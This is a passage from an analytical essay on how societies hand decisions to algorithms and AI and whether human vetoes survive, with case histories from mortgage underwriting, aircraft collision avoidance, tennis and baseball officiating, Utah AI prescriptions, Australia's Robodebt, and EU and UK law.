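In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, but use kept growing. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which the share of US employees who used AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years, and the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026.

The people who worry about AI and those who have started using it may be different people, but someone can also consistently do both. A manager who thinks AI is moving too fast will hardly slow it down by being the only person in her firm who doesn't use it, and she may fall behind her colleagues. The poll is therefore better evidence of potential support for regulation than of how individuals will behave.

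Anthropic's survey is more useful for comparing attitudes with behavior because it links the two for the same people. Those who handed over more whole tasks were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning. This may be because optimists delegate more or because people who delegate see more of the benefits. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. This fits the prediction that decisions will move to AI from the bottom of a firm upward, though it shows only what respondents expect.

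Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. The survey doesn't show how often they did this or how much was at stake, which matters because someone who leaves a routine email unchecked gives up little control.

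### The decisions missing from the records

Few of these records concern the organizational decisions that matter most to the debate about gradual disempowerment. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so many managers apparently use Claude for other parts of their work. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of US employment.

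Software is also easier to check than most decisions. A programmer can test an agent's code within minutes and undo a bad change, but a firm may take a year to learn that it hired the wrong person. People may therefore delegate more slowly outside software, or they may delegate just as quickly and notice fewer mistakes.

The number of recruiters at OpenAI's business customers who use Codex each week rose 41-fold between February and June 2026. But this figure includes recruiters who use it for any purpose, such as reports and spreadsheets, and doesn't measure how many applicants an agent rejected.

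A firm that had automated its hiring would more likely connect a model directly to its own software. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of such use followed automated patterns in August 2025, compared with about half in chat, although Anthropic reported that this share had fallen sharply by February 2026. Even these records end when the model returns its answer, so they don't show whether a manager considered a score for an hour or the score led to an automatic rejection.

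## Rules and case histories of human vetoes kept and withdrawn

The published records of AI agents cover two years at most, but US mortgage lenders, airlines and tennis tournaments began handing decisions to algorithms much earlier. Their histories show who gave up a human veto, when, and on what evidence.

### Mortgage lending in the United States

Until the early 1990s, an American who wanted a mortgage usually needed the approval of an underwriter, who read the application and judged whether the borrower would repay. Most underwriters followed guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Both companies then developed software to do the underwriters' job.

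Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, trace how quickly lenders adopted automated underwriting. Freddie Mac began a pilot in early 1994, and its system and Fannie Mae's both came out in 1995. Lenders used them for less than a quarter of eligible loans in early 1997 and just over 60% in 2001. In 2023, the two systems handled about two thirds of new mortgages. The percentages have different bases and leave out lenders' own software, but they suggest that most of the handover took about seven years and that it then slowed sharply.

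Cost seems to have held lenders back more than any dislike of algorithms. In late 1995, one approval from Freddie Mac's system cost about $400, and lenders also had to train staff and connect the system to their own software. Use jumped in 1998, during a wave of mortgage refinancing. In earlier waves, lenders had needed to hire many more underwriters.

Freddie Mac also had good evidence that its method worked. It used a one-page scoring sheet to rate about 700 loans in a few hours, while underwriters took six months to reassess the full batch of 1,000. Over the next three years, loans the sheet had rejected went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those it had accepted. Loans the underwriters had rejected did about as well as those they had approved. But these results came too late to inform the first lenders that used the software.

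The software could approve a loan by itself, but it could not refuse one. If it returned "caution" instead of "accept", a human underwriter had to decide. A hiring program that rejects applicants automatically and sends the rest to a manager does the opposite, so no human reviews the rejections.

The handover also changed lending standards. Underwriters had typically limited a borrower's debt payments to 36% of income, while Freddie Mac's system sometimes accepted 72% if the borrower had other strengths. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that adopting the system increased the number of loans that were large relative to income by about 10%. McDonald et al. (1997), in *Desktop Underwriter*, describe Fannie Mae's goal of cutting processing from eight weeks to five days, but early adopters saved only about four days. House prices in different places also began to move together more closely, because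 many lenders now applied the same rules. A mistake in shared software can affect the whole country, rather than just one lender's customers as an underwriter's mistake would.

### A human check that came back

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, withdrew a human check on its scoring algorithm and later restored it. The algorithm dates from 2000. In 2013, the FHA began to require human review of applicants with credit scores below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. It dropped this rule in August 2016, which let the algorithm approve such loans alone. ABA Banking Journal's *FHA Takes Action to Mitigate Rising Credit Risk in Single-Family Mortgages* (2019) reports that the FHA restored the rule on March 18, 2019.

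The algorithm's lending decisions in the meantime do not seem to have been bad. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) compared the affected borrowers with others who had higher credit scores. Dropping the rule increased lending to borrowers with low scores by about 10%, with no detectable rise in the share who fell behind on payments.

The FHA could still have had a good reason to restore human review. Mortgage News Daily's *FHA Reinstates Manual Underwriting for Some Riskier Loans* quotes the agency's explanation that the change had greatly increased the number of risky loans it insured. If 5.9% of loans fail, an insurer pays for 5,900 failures when it insures 100,000 loans and 6,490 when it insures 110,000, even though the algorithm is no less accurate. The FHA used human review partly to limit its total risk, which a comparison of error rates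 would not measure.

It could bring the check back quickly because lenders still employed underwriters for the loans that the algorithm referred to them. Keeping them may also have been useful when conditions changed. Khoei (2025) found that automated car-loan decisions became substantially worse relative to human ones during the COVID-19 pandemic, when borrowers' data were less reliable. However, *Rise of the Machines* (2024) describes a randomized experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting.

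### Pilots, controllers and collision warnings

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that detects other aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest to each other. This instruction is called a *resolution advisory*. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still fly the maneuver themselves, in the direction TCAS chooses.

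In 1987, the US Congress passed a law requiring TCAS, and according to Chludzinski (2018), the requirement has applied to US airliners with more than 30 seats since December 30, 1993. It was less clear whom pilots should obey if an air traffic controller contradicted the system. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) guidance on pilot training favored TCAS's advisory as early as 1997. But MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first.

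AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) describes how a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane approached each other at night over Überlingen in southern Germany on July 1, 2002. TCAS told the Russian crew to climb, and almost at the same moment a Swiss controller told them to descend. The crew did not respond at first, but descended when the controller repeated the instruction. The cargo crew was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The aircraft collided 31 seconds later, killing all 71 people on board.

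European and Russian officials disagreed about the rule even after the crash. DW reported that the Europeans thought pilots had to follow TCAS, while the Russians expected their pilots to weigh both instructions and decide. Eight weeks after the collision, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) urged governments to ensure that pilots followed the advisory even against a controller's orders. MiGFlug dates the formal change to ICAO's rules to November 2003, ten years after the US requirement took effect and 16 months after the collision.

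ICAO gave no success rate for TCAS in its letter, but wrote that the system had contributed to safety in numerous real events and cited a near miss over Japan in 2001. The stronger argument was that human overrides can disrupt coordination. A controller may not know that TCAS has issued an advisory, and a pilot who goes the wrong way can cancel out the other crew's correct response. An override can therefore cause a collision even if the decision would have been sensible in isolation.

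The rule took away pilots' formal right to choose, but many still don't do what it requires. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used European radar data covering nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38% of advisories, and either ignored or flew opposite to 58%. Their responses were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third were still incorrect. The study did not examine the reasons, so some pilots may have intended to comply but reacted too slowly.

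### Line calls in tennis and strikes in baseball

Tennis first used a machine to correct line judges and later to replace them. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs the ball's path, entered the professional tour in 2006. Line judges still made every call, but players could challenge a limited number, and Hawk-Eye's result was final. In 2017, a tournament in Milan used the system for all line calls. The 2020 US Open did the same on most courts to have fewer people on site during the pandemic. The men's tour and Wimbledon dropped line judges in 2025, while the French Open kept them.

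The handover on the men's tour took about 19 years, although Hawk-Eye's makers were already reporting an average error of a few millimeters in the 2000s. Organizers seem to have been waiting for a reason to change, or for the cost to fall, more than for proof of accuracy.

A failure at Wimbledon in 2025 showed how officials may behave once they are used to a machine. An operator had mistakenly switched off ball tracking on part of a court, and the system did not call a ball that had landed clearly out. The chair umpire had the right to make the call himself, but he ordered the players to replay the point. Wimbledon responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off tracking during a match, but it did not bring back the line judges.

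Major League Baseball introduced a challenge system in 2026, much as tennis did twenty years earlier. The umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask for a machine check (ESPN, *2026 MLB ABS challenge system tracker*, 2026). Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. In the first 47 games, the machine overturned 94 calls, or two a game (Passan, *MLB 2026*, 2026). If an umpire makes about 150 ball-or-strike calls a game, the machine changed little more than 1% of them.

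By mid-June, players had won 53.3% of their 4,452 challenges, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). Catchers won 59.4% of theirs and batters 47.4%. The overall rate had been 55.2% in the first full week, so players had not become noticeably better at spotting the umpire's mistakes, unless they had begun to challenge closer calls.

Baseball's limit on challenges gives players a reason to save them for calls they think are wrong. A firm could ration its managers' overrides in the same way and give back the ones that turned out well, but it would wait much longer than a baseball team to learn which ones did.

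Opinions about the machine softened quickly. After the first week, the New York Yankees' manager, Aaron Boone, said he liked the system "a little more", having been "pretty staunch against it", according to AP's *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball's best*. The league has still kept its umpires, although it had already let the machine call every pitch in some minor-league games. Sports can keep human officials for their own sake because spectators pay to watch the contest, not just to see accurate calls.

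### AI prescriptions in Utah

In December 2025, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the startup Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, a decision that normally requires a medical license. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covered 190 drugs, excluding painkillers and some others, and that a human doctor still had to write the first prescription.

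Ten months later, the state let an AI write first prescriptions too. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that began on October 5, in which an AI from Nolla Health chooses acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. After that, the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it, and instead reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, then checks a weekly sample.

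These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If an AI makes a serious error for a share *r* of patients, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *r*)^*n*. If no errors appear among 100 patients, *r* could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500 patients, it could be about 0.6%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the physician afterward checks a sample of 20 patients a week, the first error would take about 50 weeks on average to appear, and the physician would still have to recognize it.

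The evidence from the first pilot is encouraging but limited. In January, Fortune (2026) described Doctronic's AI as prescribing with "no doctor required", but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing its decisions after five months. They agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. When a doctor did not approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it, and in 97% of all cases at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate. This procedure favors the AI, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned and might also have objected to some that the first had approved.

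Accounts also differ on when Doctronic's reviews end. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review of the first 250 patients and after-the-fact review of the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, says doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% of those that follow. With 20 classes, that would mean 5,000 checks, rather than 250, before the AI could act alone in every class.

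### Australia's Robodebt

In 2016 Australia automated the decision about whether people on benefits owed money, and it had to abandon the method about three years later. Its welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records. Officers had previously investigated the differences by hand, in about 20,000 cases a year. Under the automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, a computer sent as many as 20,000 notices a week, and the recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money.

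The program often divided a person's yearly income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed, and calculate that she had been overpaid.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this averaging was probably unlawful, and from 2017 tribunal members hearing individual appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings, but it did not change the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court, and the government later agreed to refund more than A$700 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

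Human reviewers caught the error, but their veto let them correct only the case in front of them. Stopping the faulty system took a lawsuit that threatened the whole scheme.

### Laws that require a human

Some laws try to guarantee a human veto in advance. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorize. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

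The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a firm can have a manager click "approve" on every recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if lenders draw strongly on that score in deciding whom to accept. The court therefore looked at who had real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by trying to make the veto effective. Developers must design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. By then, employers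 will have had years to form habits without these duties in force.

Legislatures can also narrow a legal veto. The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in 2025 Parliament replaced it with rules that allow solely automated decisions more widely, as long as people can ask for a human to intervene.

Promises between governments are weaker still. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Being "involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list of targets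 in seconds.

### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules of this kind can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't perform the required oversight, so the rules create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a dubious algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when the algorithm fails. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) also reports his point that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

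Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before starting. The experiments on catching errors support his first claim, at least for people who must review every decision. They give less support to the idea that human review is useless, because its value depends heavily on which decisions people see.

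Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% wrong. Half of the 100 people who received wrong decisions appeal, as do 2% of the other 9,900. The reviewer then sees 248 cases, of which about 20% were decided wrongly. If she mistakenly reverses 1% of correct decisions, she has to catch more than 99% of the errors to improve accuracy when she reviews every decision, but only more than about 4% of the errors she sees when she reviews only appeals. A right to human review on request, like the one in Article 22, could therefore work where routine approval fails. But people have to know that something went wrong in order to appeal, and rejected job applicants rarely know.

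Robodebt supports Green's view that checking individual cases cannot repair a bad system, but it also raises a problem for his alternative. The institution he would rely on to justify the algorithm went ahead despite legal advice against it. Requiring public approval before adoption might have exposed that advice, but the public might also have welcomed a scheme that was supposed to recover money from people on benefits.

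### Which vetoes lasted

| Decision | First use | What happened to the human role | Years after first use | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages | 1994 | Software assessed most loans by 2001; people still reviewed doubtful ones | 7 | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and lenders |
| Risky FHA loans | 2000 | Review required in 2013, dropped in 2016, restored in 2019 | 13, 16 and 19 | The FHA |
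| Collision avoidance | 1993 | Advisory outranked the controller from 2003 | 10 | ICAO |
| Men's tennis tour | 2006 | Line judges gone by 2025 | 19 | The tour |
| Baseball | 2026 | Umpires kept; machine decides challenges | Less than 1 | The league |
| Utah prescriptions | 2025 | AI may write some first prescriptions | Less than 1 | The state |
| Robodebt | 2016 | Government abandoned income averaging | 3 | The government, under pressure from a lawsuit |

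Averaging the years in this table would be misleading, because these cases are well known partly for having changed. Suppose 100 industries adopted algorithms in 2000, 10 of them abolished the human veto after an average of eight years, and the other 90 still have it. Someone who studied only those 10 would conclude that a veto lasts eight years, although nine in ten vetoes have lasted at least 26. The cases are more useful for testing ideas about what protects a veto, since one clear exception can show that a supposed safeguard is not enough.

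The rules put the machine above the human most clearly in aircraft collision avoidance, where pilots have only seconds to act and a wrong override can kill everyone on two aircraft. These decisions are rare and irreversible, which counts against the idea that people will keep control of decisions of that kind. Governments that promise human control of weapons may face the same pressure to defer to machines if an attack leaves them as little time.

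Professional licensing seems to delay the handover of decisions to AI more than it prevents it. A company cannot replace doctors with an AI until the state permits it, but Utah moved from prescription renewals to first prescriptions within a year of giving permission. Licensing also lets a few officials decide, so one approval can open a whole market.

Liability can protect or weaken a human veto, depending on whether human review or following the algorithm better protects a firm from blame. When the FHA let its algorithm approve risky loans, banks increased their FHA lending by 16.1% and other lenders by about 11%. Gao and colleagues think banks may have feared that the FHA would object to risky loans approved by their own staff, and that the FHA's endorsement of the algorithm removed that fear.

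Public demand helped produce the European rules, and anger over Robodebt led to a royal commission. But public pressure works best when people can see the harm. Robodebt's victims received letters stating a specific sum, whereas a borrower who pays more for a house because software loosened lending standards across the country has nobody to complain to.

People may be best able to take a decision back from a machine when someone is still doing the work. The FHA was able to restore human review because lenders had never stopped employing underwriters. Wimbledon could bring back line judges because the French Open and many smaller tournaments still use them. If those tournaments also switched to machines, Wimbledon would lose that option even if it made no new decision itself.
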